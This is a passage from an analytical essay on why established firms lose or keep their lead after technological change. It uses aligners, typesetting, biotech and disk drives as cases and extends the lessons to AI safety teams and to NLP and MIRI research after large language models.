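Her explanation of how much incumbents invested is harder to reconcile with the Kasper story. In a passage that Wu and colleagues quote, she writes that incumbents seem to have "rationally anticipated less productive research efforts" and therefore invested no more than newcomers did. But a firm that expects its research to go badly must have some idea of what it lacks, and Kasper believed it already had a good proximity aligner. The explanation fits GCA better, at least after it understood the threat from Nikon.

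There may have been firms of both sorts. The difference affects how much an outsider can infer from a budget. Low spending on a new technology could mean that a firm hasn't noticed the change, or that it has noticed and doubts its ability to respond. High spending doesn't prove that a firm understands the change either, because a firm can invest heavily in a new technology while believing it is an improved version of its old product.

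### Other reasons the leaders fell

Kasper had many problems besides its gap mechanism. Henderson and Clark mention an automatic alignment system that wasn't accurate enough, difficulty running a high-volume factory, and several rapid changes of top management in the late 1970s.

Heim, who worked at Kasper from 1969 to 1978 and managed engineering groups there for a time, describes the company in his interview for the Computer History Museum. Cutler Hammer bought Kasper, then Eaton bought Cutler Hammer, and Kasper's aligners ended up in the same organization as wire bonders and ion implanters. Heim left partly because he thought management was losing interest in aligners. He recalls a dispute in which the manufacturing manager refused to start building a new product line until its parts list was complete. Computervision, which owned Cobilt, sued Kasper over patents and also went after Kasper's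 customers. Heim also believes that American equipment makers gave Japanese customers such poor support that they had little choice but to build their own machines.

Heim attributes the decline of Kasper and similar firms to trying to do too much at once, and he never mentions the proximity aligner. This could mean the aligner mattered less than Henderson and Clark thought. But if Kasper never understood the problem, some of its managers would probably remember other causes. Heim was also speaking in 2007, nearly thirty years after he left. His omission doesn't settle how much the aligner mattered.

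Kasper's sales began to decline in 1974, before the management changes of the late 1970s. Those changes may have worsened the decline or been a response to it, but they couldn't have started it.

The same reasoning raises a problem for the architectural explanation. Perkin-Elmer introduced its scanner in 1974 and quickly became the largest firm in the industry, while Canon's proximity aligner caught on only in the late 1970s. Kasper may therefore have lost many of its early sales to the scanner. Even with a better gap mechanism, Kasper's aligner would have had to compete with a more advanced type of machine. Semiconductor Digest gives a different chronology, in which proximity printing took the largest share of the market one year after its launch. If so, the weak proximity machine did Kasper more harm. Either way, the evidence that Kasper misjudged its own mechanism is much stronger than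 the evidence that this misjudgement ruined the company.

In GCA's case, the main alternative explanation is that Nikon was better at optics. Nikon was new to steppers but had long experience with lenses, and its *History* dates its research on making optical glass to 1918. Henderson writes that Nikon and Canon, both with extensive experience in optics, made a series of breakthroughs in lens design in the 1980s that took some years to reach their Western rivals. This was component knowledge, which GCA's groups would have lacked however well they communicated. Nikon may also have benefited from its location. *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) describes how Japanese chipmakers began to challenge American dominance in the 1980s, so Nikon probably had a growing market close to home.

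Nikon was a newcomer, but like the Navarros, who came to the rotary cement kiln from a neighbouring trade, it brought relevant knowledge, in its case of lenses. It also had no routines based on the first stepper. The case can't show whether this or its knowledge of lenses helped it more.

Some of the four changes may also have altered the ideas behind the parts, which an architectural innovation must leave intact. Henderson and Clark include a lens or similar focusing device among the basic ideas that stayed the same throughout. But Semiconductor Digest reports that contact printers had no lens and that the scanner introduced one. The stepper then replaced the scanner's mirrors with glass. If a new kind of optical system counts as a new idea, these changes were closer to radical innovation, and the leaders' trouble with them is less surprising. The proximity aligner is the clearest example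 of an architectural change, which may be why Henderson and Clark examine it in the most detail.

The researchers chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation hurting established firms, so their study cannot show how often that happens. They also conducted their interviews after the winners were known. A remark such as "merely a copy" is memorable because it turned out to be wrong. Engineers probably also dismiss many rival machines that really are copies, but have no reason to recall those cases twenty years later. Sending each firm's history to the people involved would catch factual errors, but those people also knew the outcome.

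Leadership also changed at least once without a change in how the parts were arranged. Kulicke and Soffa made the first commercially successful contact aligner in 1965 and dominated a very small market. By 1974 Cobilt and Kasper had overtaken the firm, also with contact aligners. In an industry this young, with small firms and fast technical progress, some leaders would have lost their position even without such a change.

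After 1986, a new type of machine did not always remove the leader. By the end of the 1990s, manufacturers were selling "step-and-scan" tools, which combine features of steppers and scanners. Semiconductor Digest reports that in 1999 Nikon sold 107 of these tools for one common wavelength, while its Dutch rival ASML sold 109. Nikon had lost its clear lead but was still one of the main suppliers.

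Other studies of the same industry don't always use independent evidence. In *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems*, for example, Adner thanks Henderson for sharing her data. Studies that start with many innovations, rather than a few leaders that lost their position, give a better idea of how common the pattern is. Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, examined 93 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products to test the belief that large incumbents rarely introduce them, and their results suggest that this belief isn't always valid. Kaplan and Henderson later acknowledged that the literature had many plausible but often conflicting explanations for incumbents' trouble, and no comprehensive theory. Henderson's aligner study is best read as good evidence that experience can misdirect engineers, but much weaker evidence of how often it does or how much harm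 it does.

### The break-even delay

Experience saved the aligner companies some learning but also delayed their response. A simple calculation, using invented numbers, shows when the delay outweighs the saving. It applies both to a company that must build a new machine and to an AI safety team that needs a working method for a new kind of model.

Suppose the new task requires 100 units of knowledge and everyone learns 5 units a month. The incumbent already has 60 of those units from experience, so it needs 8 months to learn the other 40. The newcomer needs 20 months to learn all 100. If both start at the same time, the incumbent finishes a year earlier.

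But the incumbent may first work on the wrong problem for a while, and this period is its recognition delay. With a delay of 6 months it finishes in month 14, six months before the newcomer, and with a delay of 15 months it finishes in month 23, three months after. The break-even delay is 12 months, at which both finish together.

A newcomer can reduce what it has to learn by hiring. If its recruits already have 45 of the 100 units of knowledge, it has 55 left to learn, which takes 11 months, and the break-even delay falls from 12 months to 3. Recruits from an incumbent may also bring its mistaken habits, so the 45 units include only knowledge that still works on the new task.

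In general, if both organizations learn at the same speed, the incumbent is slower when

recognition delay > (knowledge retained − knowledge hired) ÷ learning rate

The total knowledge the task requires is the same for the incumbent and the newcomer, so it cancels out of this formula. If the newcomer can hire as much useful knowledge as the incumbent retains, the incumbent has no lead.

Learning speeds may differ, however. GCA found it hard to learn about the new stepper even after it knew that it had to, and Henderson found that incumbents' research on radical innovation was less productive. Suppose the incumbent learns only 4 units a month while the newcomer still learns 5. The incumbent now needs 10 months for its remaining 40 units, and the break-even delay is 2 months shorter in both cases:

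| | Incumbent learns 5 units a month | Incumbent learns 4 units a month |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer hires no one** | 12 months | 10 months |
| **Newcomer hires 45 units of knowledge** | 3 months | 1 month |

Two months make little difference to an incumbent with a year to spare. They matter a great deal to one with only three months. The total amount of knowledge also becomes relevant when the speeds differ, because each extra unit that both must learn costs the slower organization more time. The break-even delay is then the newcomer's learning time minus the incumbent's:

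(total − hired) ÷ newcomer's rate − (total − retained) ÷ incumbent's rate

Old knowledge can also do harm, as Kasper's belief about processing error did. One way to include this is to give the incumbent false beliefs that take time to correct. If it has 15 units of these and corrects them at the original 5 units a month, it needs 3 more months, or 11 in total. A newcomer with the 45 hired units also needs 11 months, so the incumbent loses its advantage even if it recognizes the change immediately.

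The calculation's least realistic assumption is that all knowledge is interchangeable. An incumbent could retain 90 units and still be unable to proceed if the missing 10 concern the links between parts and everyone's work depends on those 10. The calculation also assumes that both organizations start at the moment of the change. If the newcomer begins later, the incumbent can delay correspondingly longer without falling behind. Kasper had this advantage, since it was selling a machine with proximity capability several years before Canon's caught on, but it was sure throughout those years that its gap mechanism was good enough.

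## Typesetting, drugs and disk drives: why some incumbents survived

The break-even calculation compares only what two organizations know. A company that also owns something its customers need can keep them even if it learns slowly. Mergenthaler Linotype, which made typesetting machines for newspapers and publishers, took ten years to bring out its first machine based on photography but remained one of the dominant firms in its industry.

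### How fonts protected the typesetter makers

Ottmar Mergenthaler invented the Linotype in 1886. An operator typed on a keyboard, and the machine cast the type from molten metal. *The Other Disruption* (Gans, 2016) reports that this "hot metal" method was the standard for about sixty years, and that Mergenthaler, Intertype and Monotype dominated the industry. The technology then changed three times. Typesetters began forming characters photographically in 1949, using a xenon flash. About ten years later a cathode-ray tube replaced the flash, and laser typesetting followed in 1976.

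Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, traced the typesetting industry from 1886 to 1990 to learn why established firms sometimes survive changes that make their skills obsolete. She attributes a firm's commercial success to the combination of its investment in the new technology, its technical skill, and its specialized complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to profit from the core technology. She warns that studying investment or skill alone would have given misleading results. Established firms often invested a good deal in research and still built inferior versions of the new machines, so a lack of spending does not explain why some failed.

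Their early photographic machines suggest why. Intertype was first to market, with the Fotosetter of 1949. The printing trade magazine In-plant Impressions describes it as essentially an old-style linecaster, except that it photographed a master image of each character. The Rotofoto kept Monotype's principles and its standard keyboard. According to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *Trends in Phototypesetting Provide New Problems*, makers had by then adapted all the regular hot-metal machines to photography. The Photon 200B of 1954, a second-generation machine from a newcomer, drastically cut the time needed to prepare text.

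Mergenthaler's first attempt at a photographic machine failed too. The company then recruited people who knew the new technology, had them work closely with an existing team, and designed both a new machine and a new way of producing it. Gans considers the new machine demonstrably better than those of its rivals, so not all the incumbents' products were poor.

Mergenthaler survived the ten years because of its fonts. The look of a newspaper depended on its typeface, and the hot-metal firms owned the popular typefaces. A publisher that wanted Helvetica had to get it from Mergenthaler, although the company's only legal protection was a trademark on the name. Until typesetting became digital, it was also hard to sell a font separately from the machine that set it. In a faculty interview published by UC Santa Barbara, Tripsas says that developing a new technical skill is often the least challenging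 part of a transition, and that large font libraries protected the typesetter firms because they were hard for other firms to replicate.

According to *Customer preference discontinuities* (2008), a change in what customers wanted drove each of the three transitions. Customers came to want different machines but still wanted the old typefaces, and this combination gave the incumbents time to catch up.

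But Intertype and Monotype also owned fonts, so fonts can't explain why Mergenthaler did better. Gans argues that Mergenthaler used the time to rethink the whole machine, while Intertype attached new technology to its old design. This is plausible, although comparing one winner with two losers leaves many other explanations possible. On this account, owning fonts let an incumbent exceed its break-even delay without losing its customers, but didn't help its engineers learn about photography.

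The protection ended in the late 1980s, when the industry adopted PostScript, a software standard from Adobe. Typotheque's *New Faces* reports that by 1988 anyone with the right desktop tools could make type for various typesetting systems. Mergenthaler later left the machine business and concentrated on licensing its fonts, which were still valuable but no longer helped it sell typesetters.

### Assets a newcomer can buy and assets it can't

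Economists divide complementary assets by how easily a newcomer can get them. A newcomer can buy a *generic* asset, such as general-purpose manufacturing equipment, on the open market. A *specialized* asset is specific to the product and usually takes years to build. The British company EMI introduced the CAT scanner but lost the market to GE, which already had a strong reputation among hospitals for quality and service.

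Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, argue that this distinction determines how a competence-destroying change affects incumbents. Newcomers have little reason to cooperate with the old firms if they can buy everything else they need, but they must make a deal if they need something only the old firms have.

Biotechnology is their clearest example of the second situation. In 1973 researchers published a way to recombine DNA, which made it possible to engineer organisms that produce human proteins. Until then, drug companies had discovered drugs mainly by screening chemicals. By one estimate, a scientist who moved from chemical screening to genetic engineering lost more than 80% of the value of their skills.

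A newcomer that had discovered a promising protein still had to get it to patients. Bringing a new drug from the laboratory to approval could cost more than $500 million and take up to 15 years, and about 90% of the compounds that entered clinical trials never reached the market. Biotechnology changed neither the regulator's requirements nor the way companies sold drugs to doctors. The established firms had the money, the regulatory expertise and large sales forces.

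The first biotechnology drug, a human insulin called Humulin, reached the market in 1982 through an alliance of this kind. Genentech, a start-up, discovered and developed it. Eli Lilly, which already dominated the insulin market, took it through clinical trials and sold it, so Lilly could profit from a technology it had not developed.

In steel, newcomers did not need the incumbents in this way. "Mini-mills" melted scrap in electric arc furnaces, so they did not need a traditional mill's coke ovens and blast furnaces, and they could sell their steel through existing independent resellers. Their share of American steel sales rose from zero to 50% in thirty years.

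Rothaermel and Hill tested the argument on these two industries and two others: computers, where the new technology was the personal computer, and telecommunications, where it was mobile telephony. They used financial data on incumbents from 1972 to 1997 and looked for a lasting change in the trend of profitability after each new technology appeared. They allowed for economic growth, seasonal effects and how far a few firms dominated each industry. They hypothesized that incumbents' performance would decline where the necessary assets were generic and improve where those assets were specialized.

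| Industry | Assets needed | Return on equity: year of break and change in trend | Return on assets: year of break and change in trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Generic | 1983, −0.89 | 1983, −0.38 |
| Steel | Generic | 1981, −1.54 | 1981, −0.23 |
| Drugs | Specialized | 1986, +0.38 | 1985, +0.11 |
| Telecommunications | Specialized | 1985, +0.26 | 1988, +0.34 |

All eight changes have the predicted sign, and all but the last, which uses yearly rather than quarterly data, are statistically significant at the 5% level. The sizes are hard to take at face value. Under the published formula, steel's figure of −1.54 is a change in percentage points per quarter, so return on equity would have fallen by about six points a year for sixteen years.

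The timing is a more serious problem. American mobile networks had only 91,000 customers in 1984, which seems far too few to have raised the profits of the whole telephone industry in 1985. The break-up of the Bell monopoly shortly before is at least as likely a cause. Biotechnology also had very few products on sale by 1986. With only two industries of each type, an unrelated event in one or two of them could have produced much of the pattern.

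The evidence on alliances supports the proposed mechanism more directly. After the change, drug companies entered an average of 78 alliances a year and telecommunications companies 53, compared with five in computers and six in steel. So newcomers cooperated much more in industries where incumbents had something they needed. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) conclude that when a new technology replaces incumbents' manufacturing, distribution and sales, the incumbents' best option is to cooperate with one another against the newcomers.

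Rothaermel and Hill also tested two hypotheses about differences between individual incumbents. They expected cash to help most where assets were generic, because a firm with nothing to trade with newcomers would have to buy them outright. They expected research capability to help most where assets were specialized, because newcomers would prefer a partner that understood their technology. The cash hypothesis held for return on equity but failed two of three tests for return on assets. The research hypothesis held for both measures, though one of its tests was only weakly significant. However, the study measured research capability only by research spending.

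### Whether incumbents can acquire the new skill

A company's profits can hide a decline in its research. The alliance with Genentech would have looked good in Lilly's accounts whether or not Lilly's own scientists learned any genetic engineering. The study of anticancer drugs mentioned earlier is useful here because it measures research performance.

*From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares two moves from chemotherapy to drugs aimed at particular molecular targets, one to small-molecule drugs and the other to large-molecule drugs. Both changes devalued the old skills equally. Incumbents could get all the new skills they needed for small-molecule drugs, but one skill essential for large-molecule drugs was out of reach for them and for many newcomers.

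Incumbents did not fall behind newcomers in small-molecule drugs, and in large-molecule drugs they fell behind only the newcomers that owned the scarce skill. Access to the new skill therefore seems to have mattered more in this market than freedom from old habits. If experience with chemotherapy had been the main handicap, incumbents should have trailed newcomers in both fields, including newcomers that lacked the skill.

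This finding challenges any general claim that experience holds a team back, but it comes from a single market and two transitions. Everyone in that market presumably knew that targeted drugs required new science. Kasper, by contrast, did not know that it had anything to learn about the proximity aligner. The anticancer study is therefore a better guide to changes that everyone can see than to architectural ones.

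It also confirms the weakness of the break-even calculation, which treats all knowledge as interchangeable. Mergenthaler recruited people with the skill it lacked, but that works only if such people are willing to move.

### Experience of repeating a task and experience of changing tasks

Organizations also have different kinds of experience. King and Tucci (2002), in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*, distinguish *static* experience, which comes from making and selling existing products, from *transformational* experience, which comes from changing products, markets or structures. Two firms of the same age might have very different amounts of each.

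King and Tucci studied the makers of computer disk drives from 1976 to 1995. The industry started with 14-inch drives for mainframes and moved to 8-inch drives for minicomputers, then to 5.25-inch drives for desktop machines and 3.5-inch drives for desktop and portable ones. They collected data on 174 organizations, nearly the whole industry, and modelled each firm's chance of entering the market for a new size of drive in the following year.

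King and Tucci set out two opposite predictions about static experience. If it creates habits that resist change, firms with more of it should be less likely to enter a new market. But these firms might also gain more from entering, because much of what they know about making and selling drives still applies, and managers who recognized this would be more likely to enter. King and Tucci expected transformational experience to help, because a firm that had recently reorganized or entered the previous new market should find the next move easier.

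Experience in earlier markets made firms more likely to enter the new one, which contradicts the idea that experience with existing customers generally stops firms from moving. That experience was also worth more to firms that entered, and King and Tucci infer that managers entered to get this benefit. This inference is less certain, because the data show what firms did but not why managers chose to do it.

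King and Tucci chose a type of innovation that opens a new market without making incumbents' skills obsolete, so their result doesn't show that experience still helps after competence-destroying change. Entering a market is also different from leading it. Chandy and Tellis cite earlier research on disk drives which found that newcomers initiated every change in drive size and that the previously dominant firm fell each time. Both findings can be true if experienced firms were likely to enter but were seldom first.

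Chandy and Tellis studied which firms are first to introduce radical innovations. They thought the evidence for the "incumbent's curse" was weak because it came from case studies of specialized products or from convenience samples, mostly from the United States. They count an innovation as radical only if it uses a substantially different core technology and gives customers substantially higher benefits. They define an incumbent as a firm that sold the previous generation of the product. This lets them separate the effect of incumbency from the effect of size, since a large company from another industry is not an incumbent.

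Chandy and Tellis describe good reasons for an incumbent to hold back. In some economic models, it earns the most by never introducing the new product, because doing so would reduce its existing sales. This holds even if the new product is more profitable than the old one and costs nothing extra to offer. But they point out that these models don't fully account for the long run, when the new product may wipe out the old market anyway.

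Incumbents also have advantages that the usual story leaves out, mostly complementary assets. They know what customers need, customers trust them with a risky purchase, and they have better access to distribution. They can also often survive the long wait for a new product to take off, which averaged 17.7 years for products introduced before the Second World War and 5.8 years for later ones. These advantages may help explain why the study's results cast doubt on the curse. The study's test counts only the first firm to sell a new product, so a firm like Mergenthaler, which arrived late and did well, would not be counted.

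### Setting up a separate unit

Incumbents are often advised to create a separate unit for the new technology, so that the old organization's habits don't affect it. The firm would get a newcomer's fresh start and keep its existing resources.

*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) examines how IBM responded to the personal computer in the early 1980s and how Microsoft responded to the internet in the late 1990s. Both firms missed the change at first but soon understood its importance, and both had the necessary technical skill. IBM set up an entirely new division, and Microsoft created a separate engineering group that grew to more than 4,000 people. IBM's PC business reached $4 billion, which would have made it the third-largest computer company in the world had it been independent.

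Both firms later merged the new unit back into the old organization and largely stopped competing for leadership in the new field. Bresnahan and colleagues trace this to assets that the old and new businesses had to share. A firm's reputation, for example, belongs to the whole firm even when the new business is a separate unit. Suppose mainframe customers care most about reliability, while PC buyers want cheap machines quickly. Releasing a PC early can then damage the mainframe business if the PC breaks down, but testing every PC to mainframe standards will make the PC division slow and expensive.

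When two businesses need different things from a shared asset, their managers will fight over it. If the old business controls the asset, or the two control it jointly, the new unit can't behave like the newcomers it competes with. No reorganization short of selling the unit removes the problem. At IBM, conflict with the mainframe divisions forced the PC division into strategic errors, and IBM lost its power to set standards for personal computers. Microsoft won the browser contest but gave up other profitable opportunities on the internet.

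This differs from the fear that new products will take sales from old ones. IBM's PC division was harmed by sharing before it seriously threatened the mainframe business. Bresnahan and colleagues also stress that the trouble arose from the firms' greatest strengths. A specialized asset can therefore protect an incumbent from newcomers while preventing it from acting as a newcomer would. Failure is more likely when conflict does serious harm and customers gain little from coordination between the two businesses, but Bresnahan and colleagues don't claim sharing always causes it.

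Gans objects to separate units for another reason. The unit may master the new technology, but the firm must eventually bring what the unit learned back into a main organization that still works in the old way. He prefers teams that work on several generations of technology at once, and his examples include Mergenthaler's mixed team and Fujifilm. Fujifilm kept its digital imaging units within its main research division and adapted to digital photography, while Polaroid kept its digital units apart and did not adapt.

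Gans's third example is Canon, which he says kept its market share through every change in aligners. Henderson and Clark's figures don't support this, since Canon led in proximity aligners but not in scanners, but Canon did stay in the business while other leaders fell. Gans concedes that integration has drawbacks. Canon was routinely a few years behind with new machines, and specialized teams improve separate parts more efficiently.

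Incentives complicate both arrangements. Kaplan and Henderson argue that a firm's routines include knowledge of what to reward as well as what to do. A new unit that inherits the old bonus scheme or promotion criteria will therefore keep some of the old priorities. People may also not yet know what good work on the new technology looks like. Macher and Richman (2004) conclude from case studies that different organizational strategies suit different stages of an innovation.

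Separating a new unit from the old organization seems most useful early on, when the old organization would misread the new task and the new unit can work without the old one's assets. Separation becomes harder to sustain once the unit needs something that both it and the old organization want to control.

### What an AI safety team has besides its skills

The complementary assets of an AI developer's own safety team include access to unreleased models, training logs, large amounts of computing power, and a say in whether the company releases a model. None of the industrial studies covers such teams, so what follows is an extrapolation. To separate the effect of an asset from that of the team's skill, one can imagine giving the same asset to an equally skilled outside group. If the outsiders would then do as well, the team's lead came from the asset.

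A say in release decisions is the clearest case of something that protects a safety team without improving its work. It makes other people in the company listen to the team, but it doesn't help the team understand a model. A team with a veto could base its decision on an evaluation that no longer detects the relevant danger. The authority might even keep an outdated method in use. If the release procedure requires a certain test, the team has to keep running it, and the staff who run it have a reason to defend it. Cooper and Schendel observed something similar in firms whose decision-makers owed their influence to the old products.

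A team with access to unreleased models can find a dangerous behaviour months before outsiders can look for it, even if its methods are no better than theirs. A record of being first is therefore weak evidence of skill. Early access can also lead to better methods, because a team that sees many versions of a model can check whether its tests give sensible results as the model changes. But this checking takes work, and a team under pressure to approve the next release may just run its usual tests on each version.

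Training logs and other internal records are similar. Anthropic found its three security incidents by searching its own test records, which no outsider could have done without its cooperation. Having the records made the discovery possible, but it hadn't led anyone to search them.

Computing power is the least specialized of the four, since anyone with enough money can rent it, though a small outside group may be unable to afford what a developer uses routinely. More computing power lets a team run more tests and larger experiments, which improves its results if the method works. If the method misses a new kind of failure, running it more often probably won't catch it.

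All four assets belong to the developer, so they give an established team an advantage over outside groups but not over a new team in the same company, which could receive the same models, logs and computing power on its first day. A developer that doubts its existing team's methods could set up a second team for a new kind of system without losing any of these assets. But the two teams would have to share them and might compete for computing power and the same few weeks before a release. If the older team controlled the schedule, the new one might have to work the way the older team does, which is roughly what happened to IBM's PC division. Disagreement between the safety teams could also be useful if it revealed something one of them had missed.

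A developer could instead cooperate with outsiders, as Lilly did with Genentech. An outside group might have a better method for a new kind of model but no way to try it before the model's release, and the developer could offer access in return. The owner of the scarce asset usually has the stronger bargaining position. For drugs, that mainly affected how the partners divided the profits, but for safety work it could also determine which models the outsiders test and what they may publish.

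The advantage of access can disappear, much as the advantage of owning fonts did. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, any group with enough computing power can study it directly. The developer's team would still have the training logs and would still have seen the model first.

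## Language and alignment research after large language models

Research groups also gain experience with one technology and then have to work with another. Large language models forced this change on two fields. Natural-language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language, dates to the 1940s, and language models took over many of its tasks within a few years. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, is younger. One of its oldest groups had spent years looking for an alternative to the methods that produced language models.

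In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a new kind of neural network. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer that broke records on many language tasks. OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, in June 2020. It released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Two sets of interviews record how language researchers experienced this. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. ChatGPT came out just as the interviews were starting. About two-thirds of the participants worked in universities and the rest in industry. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers, from doctoral students to heads of department. Neither group is a random sample. Gururaja and colleagues required at least three publications and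 acknowledge that they mostly heard from people who had succeeded and stayed. Only 4% of their participants worked outside the United States.

### Which skills lost their value

Language researchers used to pick a task, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, and build a model for it. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He told Quanta Magazine that he could probably reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford had worked a lot on classifying sentiment, which the field now treats as peripheral. R. Thomas McCoy of Yale says ChatGPT eliminated entire types of research, whereas a rival's paper would normally eliminate a single project.

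Knowledge of grammar also became less useful for building systems. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembers a workshop where one of the transformer's inventors stressed, almost as a provocation, that its design used no insights from language. A participant in a study by Gururaja and colleagues described linguists who had left the field because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning.

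Programming skill also lost some of its value, because shared software libraries replaced most of the code that researchers used to write themselves. One researcher recalled spending about 90% of their time re-implementing other people's papers. With the libraries, the time a new student needed to get started fell from six months to a few weeks.

Work on data gained respect. Several participants said the field used to undervalue it, and one described dataset curation as "valorized". Knowledge of language also remained useful for finding where a model would fail its users. After ChatGPT came out, many people in India planned to let a model work in English and translate the results. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India points out that a maths problem about sharing a key lime pie can be translated into Hindi word for word, but most people in India don't know what a key lime pie is.

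Individual evaluation tests became obsolete faster than before. Researchers spent about 20 years improving scores on labelling parts of speech, while models now master most new benchmarks within a few years or even months. But the skill of designing a revealing test kept its value. In late 2023, for example, Yejin Choi showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, did very badly with three- or four-digit numbers.

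The shift to large language models was competence-destroying for people who built models for single tasks, but much less so for people who tested models or prepared data. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen doubts that the principle changed. She says the field has tried since at least 2013 to learn something from a large amount of text and apply it elsewhere. Her objection is a good reason not to call every large advance a break, although the skills for applying a principle can become obsolete even when the principle stays the same.

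### How experts missed the change, and how some noticed it

Ray Mooney, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, ran a reading group that discussed the transformer paper in 2017. He found it only mildly interesting because he thought, and still thinks, that the transformer is the wrong model of language processing. He hadn't realized that a conceptually wrong model could do amazing things after training on enough data. His student Nazneen Rajani remembers thinking the paper looked like a turning point. McCoy's team considered working on transformers that summer but decided they were a passing fad.

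Mooney's reaction fits Henderson and Clark's idea of an information filter. Researchers who want to understand language will naturally ask whether a model makes sense as an account of language, and asking this gave them little warning of what the transformer could do. Status may also have acted as a filter. Most of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed looked down on work that applied a known method to one more task. Those who saw scaling up models as a reliable recipe put it in the same category. A minority who thought scaling was difficult and produced surprising results gave it higher status.

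Experience also helped some people notice the change early. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked the results that research groups submitted to a public leaderboard. He noticed that more and more of the progress came from using old or simple ideas on a larger scale, at a time when the common assumption was that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. His work on evaluation probably helped him notice this sooner, because it showed him the whole field's results and not just his own.

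Potts changed his mind about GPT-3 by testing it on logic questions. He expected it to fail and planned to show his group that it was a party trick. After several attempts, he told them it was much more than that. Kasper Instruments could have tested its belief about its aligner in a similar way but never did. Potts's test worked because he knew what kind of question should expose a system that had only memorized its answers.

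The interviewees were recalling a change whose outcome they already knew, so they may remember their doubts or foresight selectively. The interviews show that experience could help or hinder, but not which was more common.

### Access to computing and to models

Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria says the barrier to entry became both lower and higher. Anyone can learn something by typing prompts into a model, without detailed knowledge of neural networks, but studying how such a model works, or building one, takes a lot of computing power. Some participants in the earlier study taught students with no background in computer science to build language applications, while many felt that large-scale systems were moving out of reach for universities. Even researchers at large technology companies felt they didn't have enough computing power.

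The number of people publishing in the field's main venues grew from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. Tushman and Anderson would expect many entrants after a competence-destroying change, but this growth accelerated in the mid-2010s, before GPT-3, so it is weak evidence that language models drew new people into the field.

Easier entry also had a drawback, because newcomers who use shared tools may never learn about the decisions that went into them. One researcher used popular evaluation code that relied on an unstated assumption about the data format, which massively inflated the scores. This is a gap in architectural knowledge, because the code and the data could each be sound and still not fit together. An experienced researcher may be more likely to suspect such a mismatch, although experienced researchers in the study also said they usually trusted the libraries.

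OpenAI did not release GPT-3's source code, and researchers had to pay to use the model. According to Bowman, researchers in the field frowned for a while on papers mainly about GPT-3 because it was a private product. They had good scientific reasons, since nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the model or inspect its training data. But the norm discouraged researchers, including some who had access to GPT-3, from studying the system that was changing their field.

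ChatGPT ended much of the hesitation. At a leading conference a week after its release, people asked each other what was left to work on. A few days after Rajani gave a keynote there, her manager at Hugging Face told her that the company had dismissed some of its research team. Everyone who stayed would have to work either on building large models or on training them to follow instructions. University departments can't reorganize so quickly, and many doctoral students had to abandon work they had begun.

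### An alignment programme that avoided neural networks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, turned to alignment around 2003. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), its first published research agenda, covers topics such as decision theory and "logical uncertainty", or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. MIRI wanted to clear up basic confusions first, much as people had to understand Newtonian mechanics before they could aim a rocket at the Moon. It did not expect the answers to tell engineers directly how to build a safe system.

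This mathematics made few assumptions about what was inside an AI system. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which included research on how to train systems to act in ways that an overseer can assess. But in 2017 MIRI began a programme that led away from neural networks.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes a research programme that sought an entirely new foundation for the kind of optimization neural networks do by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal values to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted this foundation to be transparent and possible to align from the start, because it thought a very capable system built on the same principles as current ones would be too opaque to align, even after major progress in making such systems robust. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular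 with mathematicians, and kept most results private. They admitted that they had few demonstrations and could support their claims of progress mainly with abstract arguments, but none of them expected the research to end soon.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, its director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. This was partly because they thought the work was moving too slowly for the time left before someone built a very capable AI. Soares didn't know whether they had carried the project out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was flawed. Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the research that suited them best.

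Soares does not mention language models, though GPT-3 had been out for six months. They played a clearer part in MIRI's next change of direction, in 2023, when it made policy and public communication its priorities. MIRI later explained that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that these staff now thought it more plausible that dangerous AI would need few or no further advances in algorithms. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive to warnings than MIRI had expected, which made an international agreement to halt AI development seem less hopeless.

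In June 2024 MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, which did the older mathematical research, would leave, because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work could yield significant results in time. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

Tushman and Anderson's theory doesn't quite cover this case. MIRI's research lost value mainly because language models made MIRI's leaders think there was less time to finish it. GPT-4 didn't prove the mathematics wrong or make the researchers worse at it. A cement maker could take a few extra years to learn about rotary kilns and still sell cement. But when safety research has a deadline, a technological shift can make an approach useless without affecting the skills behind it.

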